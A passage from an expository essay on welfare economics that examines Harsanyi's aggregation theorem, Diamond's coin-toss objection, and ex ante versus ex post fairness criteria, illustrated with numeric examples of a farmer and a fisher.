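The expected log-sum passes if the logarithm is each individual's own utility function. Suppose instead that both individuals have square-root utility, so that an even chance of 9 or 1 is worth a sure 4 to each of them. Both would then choose D over a sure 3.5. But under the expected log-sum, D is worth only a sure 3 each, so the sure 3.5 ranks higher even though both prefer D. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, regards this kind of violation as extreme. A planner who applies a further concave function to people's utilities overrules their attitude to risk even when, as in D, everyone ends up equally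 well off.

| Score | Expected utility overall? | Ex ante Pareto principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weighted sum of the individuals' utilities | Yes | Yes |
| Expected log-sum | Yes | Only if each individual's utility is logarithmic |
| Expected geometric mean, Nash product or soft-min | Yes | No |
| Expected log of the total | Yes | No |
| Log-sum of the averages (SER) | No | Yes, if every individual is risk-neutral |

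SER fails the independence axiom. It scores (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally, so under the axiom a coin toss between them should be as good as either, but SER ranks the toss higher. Peter Diamond thought a planner should be free to violate independence in this way, out of fairness to the person who would otherwise have no chance.

The theorem allows a dislike of imbalance, as long as it matches the dislike of risk. With logarithmic utilities and equal weights, A beats B by as much as it beats D. If the farmer and the fisher are both risk-neutral, the overall score can prefer (5, 5) to (9, 1) only when the weights favour the fisher. A designer who wants that preference in general has to give up one of the three premises.

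### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure welfare.

The objection rests on the difference between value and utility that Dyer and Sarin illustrated with oranges. A person's choices between gambles determine her utility function, but don't show that the gaps between its values measure strength of preference. Mongin and Pivato point out that the cube of her expected utility (if it's positive) ranks all gambles in the same order but gives different gaps. The original function is special only because it lets us calculate a gamble's value as an average.

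In the logarithmic case, the farmer's expected utility is the average of ln x, but we could describe her prospects just as well by their certainty equivalent, c₁. For example, an even chance of 9 or 1 has a certainty equivalent of 3. The overall ranking is the same whether we write its score as u₁ + u₂ or as ln c₁ + ln c₂. Someone who thinks that u measures welfare will call this ranking utilitarian, while someone who thinks that c does will say that it gives priority to the worse-off, because it adds up a concave function of welfare.

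Greaves defends Harsanyi and thinks the dispute is mostly about words. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to any one numerical scale, so there was no precise quantity that Harsanyi could have confused with utility. He proposed a scale and then asked whether the good was a sum on that scale, which she thinks was the only question anyone could reasonably ask.

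Mongin and Pivato argue that the axioms don't guarantee that utility measures strength of preference, but don't rule it out either. Critics have sometimes treated the lack of a guarantee as proof that utility doesn't measure it. Several sets of additional axioms would establish the link, and each has to be judged on its merits. Mongin and Pivato also stress that additivity survives the objection. Whether or not utility measures strength of preference, how much the farmer's welfare should be traded against the fisher's doesn't depend on how a third person is doing.

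The label makes no difference to the choice between A, B, C and D, but it does affect how the choice is described. In Dyer and Sarin's terms, a person can be risk-averse relative to value, so that u is a concave function of v. The sum of the u's then penalises an uneven spread of value, but not an uneven spread of u. Sen's distinction therefore allows an aversion to unequal welfare, but that aversion must be as strong as the aversion to risk in welfare.

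### The result without expected utility

One might hope to loosen this link by dropping expected utility. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove that it can survive. They begin with a single ranking of prospects for an individual, which also serves to compare one person's prospects with another's. This ranking need not satisfy independence or continuity, and it can leave some prospects unranked. They add three premises, here in simplified form:

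- *Anteriority*: two options are equally good if everyone has the same prospect under both.
- *Reduction to Prospects*: if everybody faces one prospect and all are certain to share the same result, the overall ranking follows the individual ranking.
- *Two-Stage Anonymity*: exchanging people's positions in one branch of a lottery makes no difference.

Options B, C and D show how the proof works. B can be treated as a coin toss that gives (9, 1) on either side. Swapping the farmer and the fisher on one side turns B into C, so the two are equally good by Two-Stage Anonymity. Each person has the same prospect in C as in D, so C and D are equally good by Anteriority. Reduction to Prospects then implies that D compares with A in the same way that an even chance of 9 or 1 compares with a sure 5 for one person. In general, options are ranked by the prospects they give someone who is equally likely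 to be anyone in the population.

Either order of averaging violates at least one of the three premises if it includes its own aversion to imbalance. The expected geometric mean assigns different values to C and D, which violates Anteriority. SER with the same aggregator assigns different values to B and C, which violates Two-Stage Anonymity.

If the individual ranking follows Buchak's rule, which squares the chance of each further gain, then by the theorem a sure (9, 1) is worth 3, the same as D. McCarthy and colleagues show that this family of rules, applied to sure outcomes, gives the generalised Gini functions that Siddique and colleagues use for fair learning agents. For two people, squaring the chances gives weights of ¾ on the lower return and ¼ on the higher. A preference that looks like a concern for equality can therefore come entirely from an attitude to individual risk.

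Giving up expected utility can make the preferred split between two people depend on what the others get. With four people and the same rule, if the last two get 1 each, the equal split between the first two scores higher: (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1 and (5, 0, 1, 1) scores 0.81. If the last two get 0, the unequal split scores higher, since (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.25 and (5, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.31. This never happens with a weighted sum of utilities.

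McCarthy and colleagues' result requires a strong assumption about comparability. They need one ranking that covers both the farmer and the fisher, and they treat the two people as interchangeable. Harsanyi's theorem allows the two to have different attitudes to risk and different weights.

### Weakening the Pareto principle

To keep expected utility overall and also have a separate aversion to imbalance, one must limit the Pareto principle or change what it applies to. The usual argument for limiting it is that an individual's expected utility leaves out how others will be doing. For example, the farmer's prospects are the same in C and D, even though under C the fisher has a bad year when the farmer has a good one.

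Fleurbaey keeps the principle in two cases. If everyone has the same utility as everyone else in each state, the planner should follow their expected utility. If there is no uncertainty, the planner should prefer an outcome that is better for everyone. Comparing D with A is an example of the first case, so the planner must accept the farmer's and the fisher's own judgement of that gamble. Neither case covers C against D, so the planner may prefer D for its balance, and Fleurbaey bases a criterion on this freedom.

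Critics of the equal-risk case think society should be more cautious when bad luck would hit everybody at once. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from a fear for later generations. The population in his model already includes everyone affected, so a catastrophe would harm nobody outside it.

Peter Hammond and Broome preserve the Pareto principle for all gambles by changing the utilities. They let each person's utility include the evaluator's concern about the distribution. For example, we could subtract a quarter of the gap between the two returns from each person's return:

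u₁ = x − ¼|x − y| and u₂ = y − ¼|x − y|

Under C, each individual now gets 7 or −1, an average of 3, and under D each gets 9 or 1, an average of 5. D is better for both individuals, so the Pareto principle and the preference for balance both favor D. The totals are 10 for A and D and 6 for B and C, which reflects imbalance aversion without risk aversion.

This satisfies all three premises but makes the theorem nearly empty, because any overall utility V can be written as a sum by giving each of the two individuals the utility V/2. Fleurbaey finds the approach elegant but says that one must still work out how the concern for distribution enters the utilities, and that some simple ways of including it lead back to the planner who overrules people's attitudes to risk. He assumes instead that a person's utility depends only on her own situation.

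### When beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everybody uses the same probabilities. Economists often use Leonard Savage's theory instead, in which each person has her own probabilities, which can be inferred from her choices. Mongin proved in 1995 that this can make Harsanyi's conditions impossible to satisfy. Suppose two people satisfy Savage's axioms and agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options. If they differ in both their probabilities and their utility functions, a planner cannot satisfy both Savage's axioms and the Pareto principle.

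A sketch with two states shows why. Ann thinks that a wet year has probability 0.6, and Bob thinks 0.4. By the same reasoning as before, the planner's score is a weighted sum of their expected utilities. With equal weights, Ann's utility from what happens in a wet year is multiplied by 0.6 and Bob's by 0.4. In a dry year, Ann's is multiplied by 0.4 and Bob's by 0.6. The planner would therefore give more weight to Ann's tastes in wet years and to Bob's in dry years. But Savage's axioms require the planner to rank outcomes the same way in every state. The multipliers have the same ratio in both states only if Ann and Bob assign the same probabilities.

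Mongin and Pivato trace the trouble to what Mongin called spurious unanimity. In their example, a project gives Ann a utility of 20 in one state and −10 in the other, and Bob the reverse. Each thinks his or her own good state has probability 0.6, so each expects 8 and prefers the project to a sure zero. Their agreement rests on conflicting beliefs about the probabilities. Even so, the total is 10 in both states, and each would still expect 5 if both thought the states equally likely. Changing −10 to −25 gives a stronger example. Each still expects a gain of 2, but the total is −5 in both states. Under the Pareto principle, the planner would have to approve the project anyway.

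Weaker theories of rational choice don't help much in avoiding the impossibility. According to Mongin and Pivato, it remains even if the planner is only required to prefer an option that gives a better result in every state.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only to options that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The planner's utility for outcomes is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Mongin and Pivato reply with a case of private information. Three states have probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ann learns that the third state is impossible, and Bob learns that the first is. Each now gives the middle state a probability of about 0.04, so both prefer a bet that pays in the outer states to one that pays in the middle. Because they agree on the relevant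 probabilities, the planner should follow their preference under the restricted principle. But their combined information shows that the middle state is the true one.

A single decision-maker with several criteria can avoid the problem by using the same probabilities for every criterion. The problem returns if she has a hydrologist forecast the benefits to irrigation and a biologist forecast the benefits to fish, and the two assume different chances of a wet year.

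### When the objectives are criteria

The Pareto principle is appealing because it reflects the idea that an evaluation should respect what individuals want or what is good for them. Criteria such as speed, cost or irrigation have no preferences or welfare, so it's unclear what it would mean for a gamble to be "at least as good for" one of them.

A blog post, *Harsanyi's trick*, tests the theorem on somebody who chooses a holiday by its remoteness and its length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. She likes the most remote trip with no time at the destination as much as a month at home, and prefers both to no holiday. The post then adds two premises that look like conventions. The value of a lottery between holidays is the average of their values, and the lottery's remoteness and length are the averages of theirs. If value depends only on remoteness and length, it must then be their plain sum.

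But the assumptions don't fix a scale for remoteness. Half the maximum distance counts as 0.5 if we measure in kilometres, but 0.71 if we use the square root of kilometres. Value cannot be a plain sum on both scales, and the post attributes this contradiction to the combination of assumptions. If a lottery's remoteness is the average remoteness of its possible outcomes, and value depends only on remoteness and length, then a gamble between two holidays is as good as the holiday halfway between them. That rules out declining marginal value and any interaction between the criteria.

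A reader replied under the post that one could call any proof a trick on these grounds. The reply has some force for people, because the farmer's own attitude to gambles fixes the scale of her utility up to its unit and zero, so the scale isn't an arbitrary convention. No such attitude fixes the scale for distance, so the traveller has to choose between kilometres and their square root.

We can try to supply the missing attitude by asking the traveller how she ranks gambles over distance when the length of the trip is fixed. The Pareto principle makes sense only if her ranking is the same for every length, which is the assumption that Keeney examined. That is not enough, because the Nash product also satisfies it. She must also be indifferent between C and D, and with more than two criteria, she must ignore every other kind of dependence between them. For criteria, the Pareto premise therefore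 comes close to assuming the additive formula that the theorem is supposed to establish.

There are often good reasons not to be indifferent. The cook in Roijers and colleagues' example needs both fish and wood. An even chance of plenty of both or none of either is clearly better for her than an even chance of fish without wood or wood without fish, although the odds for fish and for wood are the same in both cases. The correlation between fish and wood matters to the cook because both results affect her, whereas in Harsanyi's setting a defender of the Pareto principle can say that the correlation between people's outcomes makes no difference to any individual.

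The principle is easier to accept when criteria stand for separate people. If irrigation matters only to farmers and fish stocks only to fishers, each criterion can represent its group's preferences, and Harsanyi's argument applies with its usual strengths and weaknesses. The argument doesn't apply in this way if the same villages eat both the grain and the fish. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, mentions another possible application, to an agent made up of smaller agents. These smaller agents could have their own rankings, so the premise would at least have a clear meaning.

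For criteria without such rankings, *Harsanyi's trick* recommends Debreu's theorem, on which Aumann also relied. That theorem gives an additive value function for sure outcomes but does not cover gambles, so it is compatible with any outer function h. A decision-maker who accepts only Debreu's premises can still choose her risk aversion separately from her imbalance aversion.

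## Does tossing a coin between two objectives count as balance?

Option B gives the first person 9 and the second person 1 for certain. Option C tosses a coin to decide who gets the 9 and who gets the 1. C seems fairer to many people, and Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a similar case to object to Harsanyi's theorem. In Diamond's case, one person gets a benefit worth 1 and the other gets nothing.

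| Policy | State 1 (probability 1/2) | State 2 (probability 1/2) | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Q | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, quote his reason for preferring Q, which is that it gives the second person "a fair shake". With B and C in place of P and Q, three claims conflict:

1. By symmetry, (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good.
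2. By independence, mixing each of them at even odds with (9, 1) leaves them equally good. The first mixture is B and the second is C, so B and C are equally good.
3. C is better than B, because it gives the second person a chance.

Diamond rejected independence, but only for social choice. He thought an individual could reasonably care only about final results, but that society also has an interest in how it chooses.

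### Which scores put the toss ahead?

A symmetric ex post score cannot rank C above B, because it gives (9, 1) and (1, 9) the same value before any averaging. With the geometric mean as aggregator, SER does rank C higher, giving it a value of 5 and B a value of 3.

A concave aggregator does not guarantee that the toss, C, ranks above B if the people dislike risk. Suppose the planner takes the geometric mean of their certainty equivalents. If both people have logarithmic utility, C merely ties with B. If their utility is −1/x, C is worth 1.8 and ranks below B, because the toss exposes both people to a risk they strongly dislike and B carries no risk. For C to rank above B, welfare has to be a concave function of expected utilities, so the planner must be more averse to imbalance than the people are to risk.

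SER also goes further than Diamond's example requires. It treats C as equal to option A, which gives both people 5 for certain, while Diamond only needs C to be better than B. SER can also lead the planner to pick a lottery even though she considers each of its possible results worse than a certain alternative. A toss between (6, 1) and (1, 6) gives each person 3.5 on average, which beats B's score of 3, yet she ranks both (6, 1) and (1, 6) below the certain outcome (9, 1).

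### The same imbalance in every state

Someone who cares about results will reply, as Fan and colleagues do, that C improves nothing, because one person ends up with 9 and the other with 1 however the coin lands. In Adler and Sanchirico's example, an ex post planner who dislikes inequality enough gives Janet and John 400 units of well-being each instead of tossing a fair coin to decide which of them gets 900.

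Diamond's defenders can accept all of this and say that the toss addresses a different complaint. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) cites the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have drawn lots, because no other method puts people with equal rights on an equal footing. Drawing lots would not have saved more people, but each passenger would have had the same chance, and nobody could have said that the crew had simply disregarded them.

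The judge also thought that drawing lots guards against partiality and oppression, which is a separate reason for doing it because it concerns the character of whoever would otherwise choose.

If the complaint is about how people are treated, though, expected utilities are a poor measure. Adler and Sanchirico adapt an example from Broome in which an official researches two people's genealogy and gives a good to whichever has less Jewish ancestry. If nobody knows the answer beforehand and both answers are equally likely, the expected utilities are equal, as with a coin toss. Hardly anyone would call the procedure fair. Equal chances matter here only when they come from a suitable procedure, and a table of returns and probabilities doesn't show whether the procedure was suitable.

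### Should the loser get another toss?

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) has a well-known version in which a parent with one indivisible treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Suppose the first child wins. The second child can point out that the parent now faces the original choice again, between giving the treat to the first child and tossing a coin. If a toss was better before, it seems better now, and the same argument applies after every toss, so the parent never hands over the treat.

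Adler and Sanchirico consider a version of this regress in which tossing uses up resources. A planner has 100 units for one of two people. The first toss is free, and each further toss uses up one unit. She scores each option by the sum of the two people's expected utilities minus half the gap between them. If she stops after a toss with T units left, the winner gets T and the other person gets nothing, for a score of T/2. If she tosses once more, each person expects (T − 1)/2, for a score of T − 1. Tossing is better whenever T is above 2, so she keeps tossing until only 2 units remain.

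That comparison covers only the next toss. A planner who foresaw her own later tosses would do better, but still badly. If she works backwards and stops when she is indifferent, she stops at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units. Starting from 100, she therefore stops at 64 and wastes 36.

The same inconsistency can arise without a second toss. Suppose that after C has produced (9, 1), the planner can redistribute at a loss to reach (4, 4). Before the toss, she rejects redistribution because it would lower expected returns from (5, 5) to (4, 4). Afterwards, she wants it because she prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1), which is worth 3. Adler and Sanchirico conclude that such a planner would commit in advance not to redistribute and later regret it.

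Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studies how social choices depend on whether the planner assesses welfare before or after the uncertainty resolves. He proves that a rule satisfying Pareto optimality and a linearity condition must be utilitarian. A rule satisfying Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a concavity condition must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. In the redistribution example, a utilitarian rejects redistribution at both times because it lowers total utility from 10 to 8. An egalitarian who maximises the lower utility rejects it beforehand, when it would reduce the lower expected utility from 5 to 4, but accepts it afterwards, when it would raise the lower utility from 1 to 4.

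Epstein and Segal reply that the regress depends on forgetting the first toss. Once the first child has won, the two no longer have equal claims. In their model, the planner evaluates whatever she can still do together with the branch that did not happen. Suppose C has produced (9, 1), so the lost branch is (1, 9), and she scores average returns by their product:

- keeping (9, 1) gives averages of (5, 5) over the two branches, with a product of 25;
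- tossing again gives (5, 5) in this branch and (1, 9) in the lost one, which average (3, 7), with a product of 21.

She therefore stops. Redistributing to (4, 4) would score 16.25, so she doesn't do that either.

Their own example has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and money is worth 0, 2 or 3 for zero, one or two units. With the product of expected utilities as the score, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. After person 1 has won the health, a planner who forgets the toss gives both units of money to person 2, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. A planner who remembers it uses the score

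u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂

which is 172 if she carries out the plan and 156 if person 2 gets all the money. The loser has less weight than the winner in this formula because the lost branch was the one that favored him.

So a planner can prefer tosses and still be consistent, but she must give up consequentialism, the view that only what can still happen matters to a choice. Two planners with the same people and the same goods may then act differently because one of them tossed a coin last week. For the parent this seems a minor drawback, since "you had your chance" is an ordinary and sensible thing to tell a child. But *When Fair Isn't Fair*, by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose the fair chance beforehand and switch to the fairer result afterwards.

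Deciding how far back the memory should go is harder. Harsanyi asked why an official's lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" of birth. If society must draft one of two people and always drafts the green-eyed one, both had an equal chance of being drafted before they were born. Epstein and Segal answer that whether a toss is fairer depends on when the accounting starts and what weights people have then, and their model specifies neither. Society should toss a coin if it regards drafting either person as equally good today, but not if it regards the lottery of birth as having used up their equal claims. Harsanyi's examples therefore don't refute the model, but a planner can't use it to determine whether a new case needs a toss.

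### Can fairness be part of the outcome?

Broome keeps independence but describes the outcomes differently. For him, being passed over is different from losing a fair toss, even if the returns are (9, 1) in both cases. If these are different outcomes, C is not a mixture of the (9, 1) and (1, 9) used in the argument, and the second step fails.

Suppose an ex post planner adds a bonus of 0.5 to the geometric mean whenever a fair toss has settled equal claims. C is then worth 3.5 and B is worth 3. She would still prefer the toss to B if it reduced the winner's return from 9, as long as that return stayed above 6.25. She would not toss again, because the first toss has already met any claim that a second could meet. This is a neater answer to the losing child than the updating rule, and it doesn't require the planner's preferences to change.

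Some rule has to limit relabeling outcomes this way, because otherwise it can make any preference consistent with independence. If we label each outcome with the whole lottery that produced it, no two lotteries ever share an outcome, so independence never applies and nobody can violate it.

Adler and Sanchirico, drawing on Broome, consider a person who faces three possible states and prefers (5, 3, 1) to (4, 4, 1) but (4, 4, 4) to (5, 3, 4). The two options in each pair give the same result in the third state, so changing that shared result from 1 to 4 should not reverse her preference. If she likes certainty because it gives her peace of mind, her returns from (4, 4, 4) are really higher than 4 in every state, and her preferences don't violate this requirement. If certainty makes no difference to her state of mind, they call her preferences irrational.

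To apply this test to the coin, suppose losing a fair toss hurts less than being passed over, so the loser's return is 1.5 instead of 1. The geometric mean of (9, 1.5) is 3.67, so an ex post planner can prefer C with no special bonus. But if the loser never finds out how the planner decided, everyone's welfare is the same whether the planner tossed a coin or simply chose. A planner who still prefers the toss must value fairness separately from welfare.

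That position is coherent, and it still rules out many choices, such as paying for a second toss. But it fits poorly with the formal theory, which requires the planner to be able to rank every lottery over outcomes. One such lottery would give "(9, 1) after a fair toss" with probability 1, which is impossible because a fair toss could have gone the other way.

### The sure-thing defence of ex post evaluation

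Adler and Sanchirico think the ex post planner is right. They argue from the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. Under this principle, if two options have equally good results in some state, neither that state's probability nor which equally good results it contains should affect how the options rank.

Ex post scores satisfy the principle because they add up one term per state. SER violates it because the effect of changing the outcome in state 1 from (9, 1) to (1, 9) depends on the outcome in state 2, even though only one of the two states can occur. If state 2 contains (9, 1), the change turns B into C and raises the geometric mean of the averages from 3 to 5. If state 2 contains (1, 9), the change turns a fair gamble into a certain imbalance and lowers the score from 5 to 3.

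An ex ante planner relies on the principle when she calculates each person's expected utility, so she needs a reason to accept it for individuals and reject it for society. Diamond's reason was society's interest in process. Adler and Sanchirico reply that this interest goes beyond welfarism, the view that only people's well-being matters to a social choice. They add that expected utilities track fair process only by accident. They consider replacing Diamond's reason with a contract theory, in which self-interested people would agree to any policy that improved everyone's prospects. But John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contract theorists, are not welfarists, and they use the contract to choose rules once, not to guide each decision.

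Adler and Sanchirico's own view still conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle. If both people are risk-neutral, for example, they prefer C to a sure 4.9, and the ex post planner overrules them. Adler and Sanchirico accept this because the two people are thinking only of themselves, while the planner also cares about the distribution.

They take welfarism as given, so the argument leaves open whether fair process matters for its own sake. SER treats a fair chance as a kind of balance in welfare, and the argument gives a reason not to.

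### A quadratic welfare function

Epstein and Segal look for the mildest change to Harsanyi's premises that makes room for Diamond's preference. They keep expected utility for individuals, the ex ante Pareto principle and continuity. In place of independence for society they assume two things about any pair of lotteries that society finds equally good:

- *Mixture symmetry*: a one-third chance of the first and two-thirds of the second is as good as the reverse.
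- *Randomisation preference*: if one person strictly prefers the first lottery and another strictly prefers the second, an even toss between them is better than either.

They prove that social welfare must then be a quadratic function of expected utilities, up to a relabelling that leaves the ranking unchanged. For two people whom the planner treats alike, and whose utilities are positive, their main example is

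W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂

with λ at least 0 and below 1. As λ approaches 1, W approaches the square of the total, which ranks options as a utilitarian would. The table uses λ = ½ and treats returns as utilities.

| Option | Expected returns | W | As good as a sure return, for each, of |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (9, 1) | 59 | 4.43 |
| Two-thirds chance of (9, 1), otherwise (1, 9) | (6.33, 3.67) | 73.2 | 4.94 |
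| C | (5, 5) | 75 | 5 |
| A and D | (5, 5) | 75 | 5 |

This planner would let the winner's return fall from 9 to about 7.87 to have a fair toss instead of B. At λ = 0 the formula is twice the product of expected utilities, so SER with the Nash product belongs to the family for two risk-neutral people.

With three people, the product of expected returns violates mixture symmetry, which requires that swapping the odds between two equally ranked options make no difference. The vectors (8, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) both have a product of 8. A one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second gives expected returns with a product of 11.1, while the reverse odds give 10.7. Epstein and Segal defend the condition by saying that treating the two mixtures unequally would show a bias between claims that society has judged to balance. This defence is convincing for mirror images such as (9,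 1) and (1, 9), but less so here, where one person's large gain competes with small gains for two others.

The example formula also needs utilities with a common unit and a meaningful zero, so that it makes sense to say one person is twice as well off as another. W depends only on expected utilities, so A, C and D tie. Fairer chances raise W, but whether the results are balanced has no effect on it.

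### What Fudenberg and Levine rule out

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that even a slight concern for fair chances can violate independence. They consider one person's preferences over money for "me" and money for "you", and use only fair coin tosses. Suppose I prefer (8, 5) to (7, 7), where the first number is mine. Now suppose a coin toss decides between one of these and (1000, 0). Because the toss already gives me a chance of coming out far ahead, I might prefer the other outcome to be (7, 7). Independence forbids this switch, even though I never preferred a toss to a sure result.

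Dropping independence doesn't make every kind of fairness available. They also prove that no transitive preference can combine ex post fairness, their name for preferring D to C, with two other conditions. The first is that the names of equally likely states don't matter. The second is that my ranking of gambles over my own money stays the same whatever you get in each state.

The proof starts with your returns fixed at 9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If I also get 9 then 1, the result is D, and if I get 1 then 9, it is C. If I prefer D to C, then I prefer "9 then 1" to "1 then 9". By the condition on my own gambles, I must still prefer it when your returns are 1 then 9. But now "9 then 1" produces C and "1 then 9" produces D, apart from the names of the states, so I also prefer C to D.

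The condition on my own gambles is stronger than Keeney's, which holds the other objective at a fixed level. The expected Nash product satisfies Keeney's condition and still ranks D above C. Someone who cares about balanced results has good reason to reject the stronger condition, because whether 9 is a comfortable result for me may depend on what you have at the time.

Fudenberg and Levine apply the theorems to standard models of fairness used in experiments. These models score only divisions of money that are certain, so applying them to lotteries requires an extension. Taking the expected score leaves out the concern for fair chances, while scoring the expected amounts of money leaves out the concern for balanced results. A mixture of the two scores can include both concerns, but then people's attitudes to their own risks no longer satisfy the independence axiom.

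### When the objectives are criteria

The arguments for tossing a coin have all involved people who could complain. The passenger in the longboat, the second child and the person who might be drafted each have a claim, and a fair chance is a way to respect it when not everyone can have the good. Irrigation and fish stocks, as criteria, have no such claims. If a manager who cares about both picks (9, 1) without tossing a coin, she hasn't wronged the fish stocks, and a toss would not have been any fairer to them.

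Diamond's own distinction also gives a single decision-maker with several criteria no reason to toss a coin. He accepted the sure-thing principle for an individual who cares about final results, and she is such an individual. Epstein and Segal's axiom gives her no reason to toss either, because it applies only when two people disagree about which lottery is better, so a single person satisfies it trivially.

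Without claims, a preference for C over B needs some other support. Repetition can provide it when surpluses in some runs make up for shortfalls in others, but a single toss has no other runs to make up for a shortfall. As Epstein and Segal remark, a toss between a bottle of wine and a steak yields one or the other, while a physical combination yields some of each. SER scores the toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) as if it were the combination (5, 5).

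Uncertainty about the weights might also justify tossing the coin. Suppose the manager doesn't know whether irrigation or fish is the only thing that matters. If she thinks the two equally likely, B and C both give her an even chance of 9 or 1 on whichever matters, so the coin adds nothing. It helps only if she refuses to assign probabilities and judges each option by its worst case. B then guarantees an expected return of 1, and C an expected return of 5. But C's guarantee disappears once the coin has landed, so she has the same reason to toss again as the parent had, and she can't answer, as the parent could, that the loser has had its chance.

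Judge Baldwin's point about partiality does apply here, because it concerns the chooser. A manager who suspects that she favours irrigation out of habit, or that farmers are lobbying her, may do well to toss a coin between options she judges equal. The coin protects her decision from bias but does not change the imbalance, so this protection gives her no reason to score C above B.

When the objectives stand for separate groups, such as farmers and fishers, those groups can have claims, and a coin toss can be fair to them if their claims are equal. SER does not account for these claims. If the possible results are (9, 1) and (1, 8), the best choice under SER is a 51 to 49 toss, whether the groups have equal claims to the water or one of them has already had it for ten years.

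## Can one criterion respect both fair chances and balanced results?

A planner who values both fair chances and balanced results will rank D above C and C above B. SER scores C and D equally, and ESR with a symmetric aggregator scores B and C equally. In response, some economists have defended one half of the ranking, and others have constructed scores that produce all of it.

### The expected equal equivalent

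Fleurbaey defends the half that concerns results. For each state s, his planner finds e(xₛ), the equal equivalent of the return vector xₛ, and then averages over the states:

Σₛ pₛ e(xₛ)

If the planner ranks sure vectors by the log-sum, e is the geometric mean and the score is the expected geometric mean, which is 5 for A and D and 3 for B and C. The returns here represent people's utilities, so a person's average return already reflects her own attitude to risk, and the planner adds no risk aversion.

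Fleurbaey derives the criterion from dominance and the two limited Pareto conditions described earlier, for equal risks and for sure outcomes. Dominance requires that if one option has a better result than another in every state, it is better overall. If the return vector in each state of an option is replaced with its equal equivalent for everyone, dominance and the continuity of the planner's ranking imply that the new option is as good as the old one. Everyone faces the same gamble in the new option, so the planner must follow their expected utility, which is the average of the equal equivalents. The averaging comes from the individuals' expected utility, so Fleurbaey does not have to assume independence for the planner.

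To defend dominance, he imagines an omniscient adviser who judges results as the planner does and knows the true state. The planner should follow this adviser. When one option is better in every state, she can work out the advice without knowing the state. SER can conflict with that advice. If climate change will help either high or low latitudes at the other's expense, and nobody's expected utility falls, the change counts as harmless under SER, although the planner is certain to think the result is bad.

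Fleurbaey agrees with Broome that if a fair chance matters in itself, it should be counted in the returns, but he does not work out how in his paper.

### When the planner overrules people

The criterion matches people's own judgement of D, where everyone always has the same return. It treats C as riskless because the final returns are certain to be 9 and 1. Two risk-neutral people would both prefer C to a sure 4.9 each, but the planner values C at only 3.

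Fleurbaey justifies this by what each party knows. Under C, the only thing the planner doesn't know is who will win, which doesn't matter to an impartial judgement. The two people agree on C only because neither knows who will lose. If they knew the state, one of them would prefer the sure 4.9. Under D, the planner knows no more than they do, so she has no reason to overrule them. Fleurbaey treats risk as ignorance of facts that already exist, and concedes that someone who believes the world is indeterministic would object.

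The argument also fails to cover a case between C and D, in which Ann faces an even chance of 9 or 1 and Bob has a sure return. The planner knows no more about the result than Ann does, but Bob's presence still changes how the planner values her gamble. If Ann were alone, the gamble would be as good as a sure 5 for her. Under the expected geometric mean, it is as good as a sure 4 with Bob there, and as good as a sure 3.19 with nine people who have sure returns. Under the minimum, its value also depends on how much Bob has. It is as good as a sure 3 if he has 5, and as good as a sure 5 if he has 9 or more.

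Fleurbaey points out that in real populations, the people who face no risk are the dead. If the planner counts them, her view of future risks depends on past generations. If she leaves them out, her view changes as people die, which makes her inconsistent over time.

No other imbalance-averse aggregator avoids the problem. Suppose the planner must follow a subgroup's preference whenever its members share an equal risk and everyone else has a sure return. The table gives returns for Ann and Bob, with even odds.

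| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gambles | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Only Ann gambles | (9.1, 5) | (1.1, 5) |
| Both gamble | (6.9, 6.9) | (2.9, 2.9) |

Ann's solo gamble averages 5.1, so it ranks above the sure 5. The joint gamble averages 4.9 for each person, so it ranks below the sure 5. Ann's solo gamble must therefore rank above the joint one. But the joint gamble has the higher geometric mean in both states (6.9 versus 6.75 and 2.9 versus 2.35), so by dominance it should rank above Ann's. For a planner with weaker imbalance aversion, smaller changes to the averages produce the same contradiction. Fleurbaey proves that only a weighted sum of utilities satisfies both requirements.

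However, the planner can respect more individual judgements than the geometric mean allows. Suppose Bob has a sure 1 and Ann prefers her gamble to a sure 4.5. The expected geometric mean ranks the gamble below the sure return, at 2 against 2.12. The generalised Gini score, with weights of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher, ranks the gamble first, as Ann does, at 2.33 against 2.17. Fleurbaey shows that the expected equal equivalent must have this Gini form if it is continuous and the planner treats people alike and follows their expected utilities whenever nobody changes rank between states. This form still permits any finite degree of imbalance aversion.

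### Evaluating persons and states together

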